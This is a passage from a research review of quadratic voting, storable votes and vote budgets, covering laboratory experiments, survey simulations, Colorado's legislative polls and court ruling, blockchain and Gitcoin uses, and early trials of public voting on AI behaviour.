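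Each participant was equally likely to be on either side. They had 10 points at stake with a probability of 3/4 and 70 points otherwise, and lost them if the other side won. A few people with strong preferences could therefore have more at stake than a larger number of opponents with mild ones.

In groups of eleven with the lower of two price levels, x votes cost x²/3 points. Each vote raised the chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points in equilibrium, so it was worth about 4.7 points to someone with 70 at stake. The seventh vote cost 4.3 points and the eighth cost 5, so that person should have bought seven votes. Someone with 10 at stake should have bought one. On average, participants with mild preferences bought more votes than the equilibrium number, and those with strong preferences bought fewer. In groups of three, the equilibrium was one vote for mild preferences and five for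 strong ones, while participants bought averages of 1.6 and 4.4.

Quadratic voting nevertheless led to better decisions. Participants used both rules over 20 rounds, and then each group chose one rule for another 20. For the groups that chose quadratic voting, the table compares the share of surplus they achieved with the share majority rule would have achieved if nobody had voted for the wrong side.

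| Group size and price of votes | Quadratic voting, actual | Majority rule without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, higher price | 93% | 79% |
| 11, lower price | 85% | 71% |
| 11, higher price | 89% | 71% |

Quadratic voting's advantage over majority rule came from rounds in which the minority had more at stake than the majority. Majority rule always makes the worse decision in these rounds and scores −100%. Quadratic voting scored 43% with the lower price and 55% with the higher one, so participants still made many wrong decisions. When the majority had more at stake, quadratic voting scored over 90%, slightly below majority rule's perfect score.

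Goeree and Zhang can explain the participants' purchases fairly well by assuming that they made random errors and overestimated their chance of changing the outcome. This helps answer how much such errors matter, which Weyl's calculations left open. His formula for large, evenly balanced electorates would match the efficiency of the groups of eleven if the standard deviation of people's estimates of that chance were about 0.5 to 0.6 times the average estimate. That is below the 0.76 at which quadratic voting loses its advantage when gains follow a normal distribution. The comparison is rough, because the formula was not designed for eleven people or for the preferences in this experiment, but it suggests that ordinary errors need not cancel the benefit of quadratic voting.

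Eighteen of the 20 groups of eleven voted to keep quadratic voting, but only four of the ten groups of three did. Some participants complained that others could buy no votes and still collect the rebate, which is more noticeable in a small group. Participants with mild preferences earned more under quadratic voting than under majority rule in every treatment. Those with strong preferences earned more only in groups of three. In theory, they should have gained in groups of eleven too, but better decisions were not always worth what they paid for votes, and they earned about the same with the lower price and less with the higher one.

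Goeree and Zhang's results show that people can cope with a quadratic price, but they don't show how well people would divide a fixed budget of credits among a dozen decisions.

### Whether the minority turns up

Students in the experiments with storable votes could vote without effort, and all of them did. Outside the laboratory, members of a minority may stay at home because voting takes effort and they expect to lose. *Minority turnout and representation under cumulative voting. An experiment* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2023) studies this problem in elections for several seats. Places that have adopted cumulative voting have often also had active minority campaigns, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in turnout is due to the voting rule.

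Voting was costly in the experiment. Theory predicts that cumulative voting will raise the minority's turnout relative to the majority's and win it a larger share of the seats. The earlier version, *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation. An experiment* (2021), reports that the results strongly supported this. A vote budget for yes-or-no decisions might have a similar effect, since it also gives a minority some chance of winning. But members of the minority would have to make the effort to vote repeatedly, and winning one decision would not give them a representative to act for them on the next.

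### What carries over to larger groups and longer series

The most reliable finding is that people can use a vote budget without calculating an equilibrium. Students at several universities, using different versions of the rule, mostly gave more votes to the decisions that mattered more to them. They also needed little practice. In Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer's experiment, total earnings were close to the predicted level from the first rounds, before most students had learned the best strategy. In Casella's later experiment on the order of decisions, participants also made few errors in using a single bonus vote.

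The gains may not carry over to larger groups. Most of these experiments drew each person's intensity of preference independently, and in theory a vote budget can then improve outcomes only a little in a large electorate. The sessions in which group members shared an intensity are closer to a real minority with common priorities, but the largest group in those sessions had only three members.

No group in these experiments faced more than three decisions in succession or six at once. With more issues, the exact number of votes a person puts on each one should matter less. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer calculate that two people who divide their votes at random, but put more on the issues they care about more, would get 75% of the surplus with two issues and 90% with eight. This assumes that both people see the whole list before they vote. If 100 decisions arrived one at a time, people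 could also run out of votes too early or save them for too long, and experiments with three decisions are too short to show how common this would be.

Assigned preferences make welfare easy to measure, but they also make voting somewhat easier, because the students knew exactly how many points or cents each outcome was worth to them. Someone voting on how an AI system should discuss abortion has to work out how much each outcome matters to them, and the answer may depend on how the organisers word the question. The experiments with vote budgets also gave everyone the same total at stake, or at least the same on average, so they do not show what happens when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else.

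The computer also formed new groups of students after every round, so a majority could not learn which issues a particular minority would defend, and nobody had a reason to use votes to punish old opponents. Users who vote on the same AI system year after year could learn which issues a minority will defend and use their votes to retaliate.

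## Surveys and simulations with real voters' preferences

A single survey yields only one set of results for each voting rule, so researchers use the answers to simulate many other electorates. Under a vote budget, even a ballot with several decisions counts as one observation, because voters who use a vote on one decision can't use it on the others. In *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2010) created these electorates with a statistical technique called bootstrapping.

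### Rerunning an election

Suppose 300 people say in a survey which side they take on each decision, how much they care and where they would use a bonus vote. A computer picks one of them at random, copies all of that person's answers into a new electorate and returns the person to the pool. It does this 300 times, so some people appear several times and others not at all. It then works out the results under majority rule and with the bonus vote, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times.

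The simulations keep each person's answers together, so they preserve any tendency for the same people to lose on several decisions. But they treat voters as independent, so they leave out events such as a scandal that changes many people's minds at once.

The results also apply only to groups about as large as the original sample. In an evenly divided population, the share of supporters typically differs from 50% by about 3 percentage points in a random group of 300, but by about 0.05 points in a group of a million. A minority that wins a contest in 20% of the simulations with 300 voters would probably almost never win in a much larger electorate drawn from the same population.

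### The Columbia student elections

In spring 2006, Casella and colleagues attached a short survey to the student election ballots of two schools at Columbia University. They studied only the contests between two candidates or party lists, three at the School of General Studies and four at Columbia College. Students rated how much they cared about each contest from 1 to 10 and said where they would have used one bonus vote. The researchers matched these answers anonymously to the students' actual votes. After removing unusable answers, they had data on 276 students from General Studies (58% of those who voted) and 502 from the College (24%).

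In these samples, the bonus vote would not have changed any of the seven results, but the College's contest for academic affairs representative shows how it could have changed one. The winner had 230 supporters, who gave the contest an average rating of 4.9, while the loser had 195 supporters, who gave it 6.1. The loser would have received 38 bonus votes and the winner 30, reducing the winner's lead from 35 votes to 27.

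To measure welfare, Casella and colleagues rescaled each student's ratings to add up to the same total. A student who rated every contest 10 therefore counted the same as one who rated every contest 5. By this measure, the loser's supporters in the academic affairs contest had very slightly more at stake than the winner's.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each school under four assumptions about where students would use the bonus vote. The table shows how often the minority side won at least one contest.

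| Where students use the bonus vote | General Studies | Columbia College |
|---|---|---|
| Where they said they would | 16% | 11% |
| According to a statistical model of their answers | 14% | 15% |
| On the contest they rated highest | 16% | 23% |
| The same, but never on the most one-sided contest | 15% | 29% |

The paper's summary gives a 15 to 30% chance of a minority victory when the minority feels particularly strongly. That range fits the last three figures for the College, but the chance was only 11% when the simulations used the students' own choices.

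When the minority won at the College, total welfare rose in 86% to 96% of cases, depending on the assumption. At General Studies, it rose in 72% of cases at most, and the average effect was slightly negative when students voted as they said they would. Theory predicts this difference. In the two close contests at General Studies, both sides felt about equally strongly, so total welfare depended little on which side won. At the College, nearly all the minority victories came in the academic affairs contest, where the minority cared more. A minority victory there would have raised welfare in 40% of the simulations, but the minority won in only 9% to 28%.

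Supporters of the losing candidate in that contest were also more likely than other students to lose other contests, so letting them win once spread victories more evenly. In the College simulations with a minority victory, the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, fell in at least 90% of cases and by 12% to 13% on average.

The samples probably overstated the chance of minority victories in the real elections. The winner of the academic affairs contest had 54% of the votes in the sample but 63% in the full electorate (1,060 votes to 634). Casella and colleagues could not explain the difference. They present their results as estimates for a population like their sample, not for Columbia's students as a whole.

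The bonus votes were also hypothetical, and the survey did not tell students to imagine that everyone else had one too. Even so, 89% of the General Studies sample and 81% of the College sample chose a contest they had rated highest. In the statistical model, about a third of the choices went to the most prominent contest regardless of its rating, and almost none went to a contest because it was close. Students would have had trouble judging closeness anyway, because about half of the General Studies students who predicted the presidential contest named the wrong winner.

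### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez used the same method in 2016 to test both storable votes and quadratic voting on state policy. They first asked 94 Californians about ten propositions that might appear on the November ballot. They then chose four that were easy to understand, that some people felt strongly about and that neither side was likely to win by a landslide:

- allowing bilingual classes in public schools again
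- requiring police to check the immigration status of people who commit an infraction, and to report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities
- requiring teachers to work for five years instead of two before they can get tenure
- requiring a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion

The 647 Californians in the main survey came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents first voted for or against each proposition, or abstained. They then divided 100 points among the four propositions to show how important each was to them. The study uses these points to measure intensity, so everyone has the same total at stake.

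Casella and Sanchez then randomly divided the respondents into two samples. After removing unusable answers, they had 306 people with one bonus vote to add to their regular votes and 313 with a simplified quadratic ballot. They promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of any proposition that passed, so that the choices would have some consequence.

On the quadratic ballot, respondents chose one of four colours, which determined how many votes they had and how much each one counted. The ballot had no credits or prices, but the last column of the table shows how many credits these votes would require under exact quadratic pricing.

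| Colour | Number of votes | Weight of each vote | Total weight | Cost in credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.32 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The ballot thus works like a budget of about four credits. A voter who concentrates on one proposition can cast a vote worth two ordinary ones, but then cannot vote on the other three. Voters mainly lose the ability to cast votes of different weights, such as a heavy vote on one proposition and a light one on another.

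Red was the most popular choice, picked by 40% of respondents, although it was the best choice in theory for only 24% of them, given how they had divided their points. Fewer than 10% chose blue. According to a statistical model of the answers, people tended to choose red once their top proposition had about 1.3 times as many points as the next. When Casella and Sanchez fitted the same model to the theoretically best choices, the ratio was about 2.35. Once they had chosen a colour, though, people mostly put their votes on the propositions they cared about most. In the other sample, 74% used the bonus vote on their top proposition.

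### What happened when the votes were counted

Neither rule changed any of the results. Majorities in both samples supported bilingual classes and public votes on infrastructure, and opposed the other two propositions. The immigration proposition had the closest vote. In the bonus-vote sample, it failed by 129 votes to 125 under majority rule and by 181 to 170 with the bonus votes. In the quadratic sample, it failed by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 with the weighted votes.

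In the quadratic sample, the side with more points won every time, so both majority rule and quadratic voting captured the full surplus. In the bonus-vote sample, supporters of the immigration proposition gave it more points in total than its opponents did, but lost. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that this one result reduced the share of surplus captured to 60.4% under both rules.

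The bonus vote widened the gap, although it should have helped the supporters. Of the 23 people who gave immigration the most points but used their bonus vote on another proposition, 16 were supporters. Of the 20 who used it on immigration although another proposition mattered more to them, 14 were opponents. With numbers this small, the pattern could be a coincidence, but a few careless or confused votes can decide a close contest.

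Casella and Sanchez then ran 10,000 simulations based on each sample. As in the Columbia study, they used four alternative assumptions about how people vote: as they did in the survey, according to the statistical model, in the theoretically best way, or half the time in the best way and half the time at random. They also combined the two samples to test both rules on the same people. The combined simulations leave out the first assumption because nobody had used both ballots. The table shows averages over the assumptions used in each case.

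| Simulations | At least one minority victory | Share of surplus | Share of surplus under majority rule | Welfare losses when a minority won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus vote, own sample | 35% | 86% | 72% | 11% |
| Quadratic voting, own sample | 30% | 98% | 95% | 31% |
| Bonus vote, combined sample | 18% | 94% | 90% | 14% |
| Quadratic voting, combined sample | 34% | 97% | 90% | 13% |

The bonus vote and quadratic voting both produced more surplus than majority rule on average under every assumption, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The results were less favourable when people voted as they had in the survey. Minority victories then lowered welfare 28% of the time with the bonus vote and 36% of the time with quadratic voting.

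Simulated voters who took the correct side but placed their bonus votes or chose their colours at random still had about the same average welfare as under majority rule.

### How the samples affected the comparison

In the separate simulations, quadratic voting captured 98% of the surplus, compared with 86% for the bonus vote, but much of that gap may reflect differences between the two samples. Majority rule already captured 95% in the quadratic sample and only 72% in the bonus-vote sample, mainly because of the immigration proposition. A minority victory on that proposition would have raised welfare in 52% of the simulations based on the bonus-vote sample, but in only 18% of those based on the quadratic sample.

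This was probably chance, because Casella and Sanchez assigned people to the samples at random and the two groups divided their points on immigration in statistically similar ways. When a contest is nearly tied in both votes and points, replacing a few respondents can change whether the majority is also the side that cares more.

Combining the samples reduces quadratic voting's lead to 97% against 94%. It also reverses the comparison of how often minorities win, with quadratic voting now producing nearly twice as many simulations with a minority victory as the bonus vote. These victories lower welfare about as often under both systems. Quadratic voting's minority victories had looked riskier in the separate simulations because majority rule already made few mistakes in the quadratic voting sample.

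The remaining difference in minority victories is partly due to the design of the ballots. People with a bonus vote also cast a regular vote on every proposition, while people who chose a single red vote could not vote on the other three. When Casella and Sanchez added regular votes to the quadratic ballot in the combined simulations, the share with a minority victory fell from 34% to 21%, close to the bonus vote's 18%. The share of surplus fell only from 97% to 95%. Keeping a regular vote on every proposition may therefore matter more than the quadratic rule for extra votes.

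These figures are of little use for judging how small minorities would fare, because the researchers avoided propositions likely to produce a landslide, and most of the simulated minorities were therefore close to half of the voters. At Columbia, the minority never won any of the three most one-sided contests. The simulations support using a vote budget to correct close decisions, but a group of a tenth of the electorate would need far more votes to concentrate than either ballot offered.

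### Do quadratic answers predict what people do?

The simulations measure welfare by ratings and points that people could misreport without penalty. Other researchers have tested whether people's votes on a quadratic ballot match what they later do. They usually compare the ballot with a Likert scale, which asks people to choose one answer from a range such as "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor".

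In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) asked American voters about ten proposals, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned respondents to a seven-point Likert scale (1,095 completed the survey), a quadratic ballot with 100 credits (1,048), or both in succession (1,055). The company Collective Decision Engines designed both questionnaires.

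The quadratic ballot made it harder for respondents to claim that they cared strongly about every issue. Among people who used both methods, 13.1% gave one of the two strongest possible answers to at least eight of the ten proposals on the Likert scale, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many proposals on the quadratic ballot. One respondent gave extreme answers on the Likert scale to every issue except deportation, while their quadratic ballot showed that they cared most about guns, health care, abortion and the fight against Islamic State.

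Quarfoot and colleagues then asked people which issues they would like more information about in order to take action. People requested it on about 42% of the proposals they strongly supported on the Likert scale, and on about 43% of those for which they cast at least three votes on the quadratic ballot. But the quadratic ballot also distinguished between levels of strong support, as people who cast four or more votes were more likely to request information than those who cast three. Ticking a box to request information takes little effort, so this is a weak test of commitment.

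Cavaillé and colleagues used more demanding tests. In October 2018, they asked 3,551 people from a representative panel of American adults about ten policies. They randomly gave each person one of three questionnaires: a Likert scale, the same scale followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally, or a quadratic ballot with 100 credits.

Each respondent had a chance to win $100 and could promise part of the prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, the researchers contacted some of the respondents again, and 1,569 took part. They could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could change their gift to another participant after learning which causes that person had supported.

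Cavaillé and colleagues compared the behaviour of people at opposite ends of each scale. For the donations, the difference was significantly larger with the quadratic ballot than with the Likert scale. For the later tasks, it was at least twice as large, although these estimates are less precise because fewer people took part. Adding the importance question to the Likert scale increased the difference by half at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. But the second round was too small to show that the quadratic ballot was better than the Likert scale and the importance question together.

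Part of the advantage may come from how the ballot spreads out people's answers. Casting many votes on one issue leaves fewer credits for the others, so the people who do it are a smaller and more committed group than those who choose the strongest answer on a Likert scale. This makes it easier to find the people who care most. But Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the random variation in the answers grew along with the useful information, so the ballot may not predict any particular person's behavior much better.

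The quadratic ballot also better identified people whom a policy would directly affect. Nearly everyone who used the Likert scale strongly supported equal pay for men and women, so their answers did little to show who had a personal stake in it. On the quadratic ballot, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women.

Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues also compared the two methods in *I Can Show What I Really Like* (2021), which extended quadratic surveys from public policy to research on how people use technology. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Organize, Then Vote* that the earlier study found quadratic answers matched people's behaviour more closely than Likert answers, particularly when resources were limited, such as when designers must choose which user feedback to act on first.

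Better information does not necessarily lead to different decisions. Bassetti, Chen and Dias, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, describe a small pilot in Brisbane, Australia. They randomly assigned suburbs to a Likert or a quadratic survey on ten local issues, sent summaries of the results to city councillors, and then compared the councillors' votes with the residents' answers.

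When residents' support for a policy was 10 percentage points higher, councillors' support was about 7.4 points higher with the quadratic reports and 7.1 points higher with the Likert reports. Bassetti and colleagues detected no difference between the two. Every councillor received one kind of report or the other, so the comparison cannot show whether either kind influenced them. The city had only 27 councillors, and some may simply have followed their party.

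### How hard the ballots are to use

People can complete quadratic ballots, but these take longer than rating scales and put some people off. In the study by Quarfoot and colleagues, people spent an average of 132 seconds on the quadratic ballot and 102 on the Likert scale, not counting a 90-second introductory video. They revised their answers on 35% of the proposals on the quadratic ballot, compared with 8% on the Likert scale. Quarfoot and colleagues take this as a sign of careful thought, although people may have made some of the changes to stay within the budget or use up leftover credits.

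Completion rates were similar, at 65% for the quadratic ballot and 68% for the Likert scale. Participants liked the quadratic ballot slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10 on average compared with 8.5 for the Likert scale, and some complained that the budget kept them from expressing how they felt. In the study by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic version, compared with 1% for the other versions. Dropout related to party or ideology could have biased the results, but the researchers found no sign of it.

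In the study by Quarfoot and colleagues, fewer people than expected abstained on any given proposal. The researchers suspect that some people bought single votes on issues they had no opinion about, just to use up their credits. Thousands of these votes could outweigh those of a small minority that cares a great deal. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest letting people save unused credits for later ballots, which would give them a reason not to buy such votes.

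Cheng and colleagues studied the mental effort of quadratic voting. They asked 40 people in an American college town to divide credits among either 6 or 24 social causes. Half voted using an ordinary list, and the other half sorted the causes into positive, neutral and negative groups before voting. Everyone had first watched a video about quadratic costs and passed a short quiz. After voting, they completed a standard questionnaire that measures mental workload from 0 to 100.

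| Type of ballot | Average workload, 6 causes | Average workload, 24 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 43 | 35 |
| Sort first, then vote | 35 | 42 |

Each average comes from only ten people, and none of the differences was statistically significant, so the study does not show that longer ballots are harder, as the researchers had expected, or that sorting makes them easier. People may also save effort on a long list by thinking less about each item. With 24 causes, those who sorted first spent more time on each one and moved around the list less while voting. Of the 20 people who sorted first, 11 said they felt good about their final answers, compared with 6 of the 20 who used the ordinary list.

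In interviews, 39 of the 40 participants said that working out their preferences took mental effort. Many found it hard to decide exactly how many votes to cast on each cause, and a quarter mentioned the effort of keeping track of their remaining credits. Even if software did the arithmetic, people would still have to decide how many votes each cause deserves.

The California ballot avoided most of this work by offering only four colours, and respondents needed no training video. But many of them gave up their say on three propositions to cast a single heavy vote, even though their own points suggested spreading their votes more widely. With a bonus vote on top of the regular ones, people only have to choose which decision matters most, and those who choose badly still have a vote on everything else.

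## Use in legislatures, governments and online communities

The longest record of quadratic voting outside research comes from Colorado. Each year the state legislature sets aside a small part of its budget for new programmes, and the majority party decides which bills get the money. In spring 2019, according to The Colorado Sun (2019), more than 100 bills costing over $120 million were competing for about $40 million. The year before, the Democratic representative Chris Hansen had tried giving each House Democrat 15 equal votes to cast for 15 bills. The bills ended up with similar totals, in what Hansen called a "big blob".

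A mutual friend then introduced Hansen to Weyl, who suggested quadratic voting. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that the 41 House Democrats each received 100 credits to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent everything on one bill, and many cast single votes for a large number of bills. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin. The single votes probably did little harm here, because a lawmaker who casts one vote for almost every bill adds about the same amount to all of them and hardly changes the ranking.

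Two of the session's most significant proposals, on legalising sports betting and permanently ending taxpayer refunds, received few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had realised that both would go ahead wherever they ranked. If he was right, his colleagues voted as theory predicts, and the ranking understated how much they cared about both.

Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills that year because they worried about glitches in the new software. Rachel Zenzinger, who chaired the Senate's appropriations committee, thought ranking was a simpler way to reach a similar outcome. The two lists are hard to compare, since House members mostly chose bills from their own chamber. Party leaders then reconciled the lists and funded more than 40 bills, including some with low rankings.

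### Five years of polls

The poll became routine, and RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* lists the later rounds. Each party group in each chamber held its own poll. RadicalxChange, a non-profit that Weyl helped to start, supplied the software, so its favourable view of the results is not independent.

| Year | Who voted | Ballot | Bills | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | House Democrats | Quadratic, 100 credits | 107 | $40 million |
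| 2021 | House and Senate Democrats | Quadratic | Over 80 | $50 million |
| 2022 | House and Senate Democrats, Senate Republicans | Quadratic | Dozens | $40 million |
| 2023 | House and Senate Democrats | Quadratic, 99 credits | 140 | $30 million |
| 2024 | House and Senate Democrats | A limited number of choices | Over 200 | $25 million |

None of these polls was binding, and lawmakers disagreed about how much they mattered. In *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results*, a 2023 report by the local public radio station KUNC, Hansen says the results "highly correlate" with which bills pass. Steve Fenberg, the president of the Senate, calls them just one data point. Both could be right, because popular bills would tend to pass under any method.

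One of Senator Kerry Donovan's bills, which would have spent $3 million a year on investigating wildfires, passed the Senate unanimously in 2022, but the House never gave it another hearing. Donovan told KUNC that a low ranking in the poll was the only logical explanation (*A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills*, 2022). She also said that lobbyists knew when the poll took place and emailed lawmakers beforehand to ask for their votes.

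A high ranking also did not guarantee that a bill would pass. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023) reports that a bill to buy cameras for detecting wildfires ranked second in 2023 but failed in the House. The House Democrats' poll had apparently ranked it low, so the high ranking may have come from the Senate.

The camera bill was unusual in having a Republican sponsor. Republicans were a systematic minority in the legislature, and they told Colorado Politics that Democrats had excluded them from the process and usually left their bills off the list. Hansen said he had offered them the method, and Senate Republicans used it in 2022, but only among themselves. Republicans therefore could not save credits on minor bills to outvote Democrats on an important one. The polls helped allies choose among projects that most of them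 liked, but gave the minority party no bargaining power.

### The court case

The lawmakers voted anonymously, and for years their leaders refused to publish even the totals. In 2023, a conservative group, the Public Trust Institute, and a Colorado resident sued. In the Denver District Court's *Order re Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), Judge David Goldberg ruled that the poll violated the state's open meetings law. The legislature had argued that members filled in the poll alone and decided nothing, since every bill still needed a public vote. Goldberg replied that the law covers the whole process of making policy, and that the poll amounted to both a meeting and a secret ballot. He called quadratic voting itself useful and lawful, and banned only its use without full transparency.

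Hansen wanted secrecy so that colleagues could not pressure each other. Secrecy also makes deals over votes harder to enforce. But Goldberg argued that a lawmaker's rankings can reveal "trading relationships" with other legislators, and that constituents have a right to know about them. A legislature that has to publish its ballots therefore loses the main protection against collusion. Private citizens can keep their ballots secret because they represent only themselves.

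The Democrats switched to an online form on which members chose a limited number of bills in three categories, and published the answers under members' names, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). They could have kept the credits and published everyone's choices. The new method resembles the one that Hansen had given up after 2018. Before the ruling, Fenberg had said that Senate Democrats would probably stop using quadratic voting, according to Roberts's *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*. There seems to be no public report of either chamber returning to it in 2025 or 2026.

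Other parts of the state government tried the method. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* (Erichsen and Prewitt, 2021) describes how groups of officials from different agencies used it in 2020 to rank their goals for the year. They practised by voting on their favourite sports teams, argued for their proposals and then voted. A task force of ten public and private agencies voted on 19 proposals for behavioural health and strongly supported creating a new state agency, which the governor endorsed. In other cases the governor's office did not adopt the results, which disappointed some participants. RadicalxChange's history of the Colorado experiments, which runs to 2023, mentions no later use by these agencies.

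### Taiwan and other public uses

Taiwan's government has opened quadratic voting to a much larger group through its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly contest for projects that use data and technology to solve public problems. Audrey Tang, who helped bring quadratic voting to the contest while serving as a government minister, was also on the board of RadicalxChange. Tang said the organisers introduced it when competition between the teams became fiercer. Each judge received 99 credits. Ten votes for one project would take 100 credits, so a judge could cast at most nine, which left 18 credits for other projects.

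In 2020, more than 10,000 members of the public voted online to help choose the winners (Taiwan Today, 2020). A panel also votes in person, according to Tang, and five teams win each year. The public's votes therefore help decide a real result, although it is unclear how much they count compared with the panel's. The stakes differ from those of a policy vote, because people whose favourite team loses do not have to live under a rule they oppose.

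Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon is still running and invited entries for its international track in May 2026. It is unclear whether it still uses quadratic voting. *Quadratic Voting* (2026), a guide from the software-funding organisation Gitcoin, describes quadratic voting as the contest's current method. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' announcement of the 2024 awards, *2024 Presidential Hackathon Awards Ceremony Showcases Taiwan's Data-Driven Innovation*, refers only to a "three-stage review process".

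Volt Germany, a pro-European party, used quadratic voting at a congress in Leipzig to rank topics for its manifesto. On education, most voters cast two or three votes, while a smaller group cast between five and seven. The city council of Gramado in Brazil has used the method to set its priorities for the year and to agree on tax amendments. Tax amendments are closer to the contested decisions that vote budgets are meant for, but few details are available about how the council voted or what it would have decided without quadratic voting.

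No legislature, government or company appears to have used storable votes, or the simpler bonus vote, to make binding decisions.

### Square roots in blockchain communities

Many online communities built around blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, vote on how to run their software and spend common funds. Members often get one vote for every token they own, which gives the largest owners most of the power. To reduce that power, communities that use the voting platform Snapshot can make each person's votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens then has ten times as many votes as someone with 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

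People call this quadratic voting, but it may not involve a vote budget. Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, distinguish three versions. The table shows what each would mean for a member with 100 tokens and four proposals to vote on.

| Version | Votes if the member supports one proposal | Votes if the member supports all four equally |
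|---|---|---|
| Divide the tokens, then take square roots | 10 | 5 on each |
| Take the square root, then divide the votes | 10 | 2.5 on each |
| Take the square root and use it on every proposal | 10 | 10 on each |

The first version is quadratic voting with tokens as credits. The second works like storable votes with a budget of ten. In the third, supporting one proposal doesn't reduce the votes a member can cast on the others, so the votes don't show how strongly members feel. Communities end up with something like the third version whenever they hold separate votes and members keep their tokens after each one. In all three versions, people who own more tokens start with more influence, so a poor minority has less voting power to concentrate on a proposal than a rich one.

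Kovalchuk and colleagues write that the third version, unlike the others, is safe from false identities. This is doubtful, because members could gain votes by splitting their tokens among several accounts, just as they could by splitting credits. Kovalchuk and colleagues also warn that people who vote last can exploit the running results, and recommend cryptography that hides the votes until voting ends.

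### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

Quadratic funding uses a related formula to divide money among projects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it with Zoë Hitzig and Weyl. People donate their own money to the projects they like, and a sponsor adds to the donations. If n people give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project's total funding, including the donations, should be

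(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

A project that receives $100 from one person gets nothing extra, while one that receives $1 from each of 100 people gets $10,000 in total, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If the sponsor cannot afford all the additions, it scales them all down. Gitcoin, the best-known user of a version of this formula, had distributed more than $60 million to over 3,000 open-source software projects by 2022.

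Gitcoin uses the same square root as quadratic voting, but its donors do not have equal budgets, and they can spend whatever they do not give on anything else. Every project can also receive something, whereas a yes-or-no decision has a losing side. Gitcoin's record is therefore weak evidence about whether a minority can win decisions against a majority. It is more relevant to cheating, because false accounts bring in real money. The person who gave $100 could divide it among 100 accounts and raise the amount added from zero to $9,900.

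Real donors can also gain by coordinating. Suppose two projects have 50 supporters each, and every supporter gives $1 to their own project. Each project gets $2,500. If all 100 people instead agree to give 50 cents to each project, each project gets $5,000, although nobody has donated more. Identity checks would not detect this, and an organiser would struggle to tell it from sincere support for both projects.

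Gitcoin developed Passport, a system that scores the evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person. Its guide says protection against false accounts is still imperfect on blockchains, but doesn't give figures for how much money false accounts obtained, how much Passport saved or how many honest donors it put off. Those figures would matter to anyone planning to give every user of an online service a vote budget. The guide also mentions grant rounds in which people vote with free credits instead of donating, but gives no dates or results. It shows that Gitcoin was still promoting quadratic methods in February 2026, but not that its regular funding rounds were continuing.

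### Deleted ballots and fresh budgets

Colorado came closest to a comparison with other voting rules. House Democrats went from equal votes in 2018 to credits in 2019, but the bills also changed. A better test would have recounted one year's ballots under another rule, for example by giving each lawmaker a single vote for every bill they supported. This would show whether the extra votes changed which bills ranked highest, though not how lawmakers would have voted under different rules. Such a recount is no longer possible for the polls in the court case, because RadicalxChange deleted the individual ballots after adding them up.

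The Colorado polls also came closest to following the same voters over time. Many House Democrats must have voted in more than one between 2019 and 2023, although elections changed the membership. But everyone received new credits for each poll and could not save any for the next, so a lawmaker whose favourite bill lost in 2021 had no more influence in 2022 than a colleague whose favourite had won. Even if the ballots had survived, they could not have shown whether people save votes for later decisions, or whether a majority learns which decisions a minority will spend its votes on.

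## Trials of quadratic voting on how AI should behave

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams that the company funded in 2023 to test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. One team, led by Tanusree Sharma, built Inclusive.AI, a website where people discuss a contested AI behaviour and then use tokens to vote on how to change it. The team ran two experiments, one on an AI's account of a political debate and the other on stereotypes in generated images. In both, the software randomly assigned participants to quadratic voting or another rule, which allowed a direct comparison that the Colorado polls did not.

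### From conversation to vote

For the experiment on political video, Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, recruited 114 Americans who already used generative AI and paid them $30 each. Participants went through five steps:

1. They watched a two-minute introduction, then looked at a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and a description of it by OpenAI's GPT-4.
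2. A chatbot asked whether they found the description useful, and followed up with questions about what they wanted from it.
3. They discussed the same subject in a live group chat, which offered suggested topics in case nobody knew how to begin.
4. They divided their tokens among four options for changing the model. The vote stayed open for 48 hours.
5. They answered a survey about how fair and democratic the process was.

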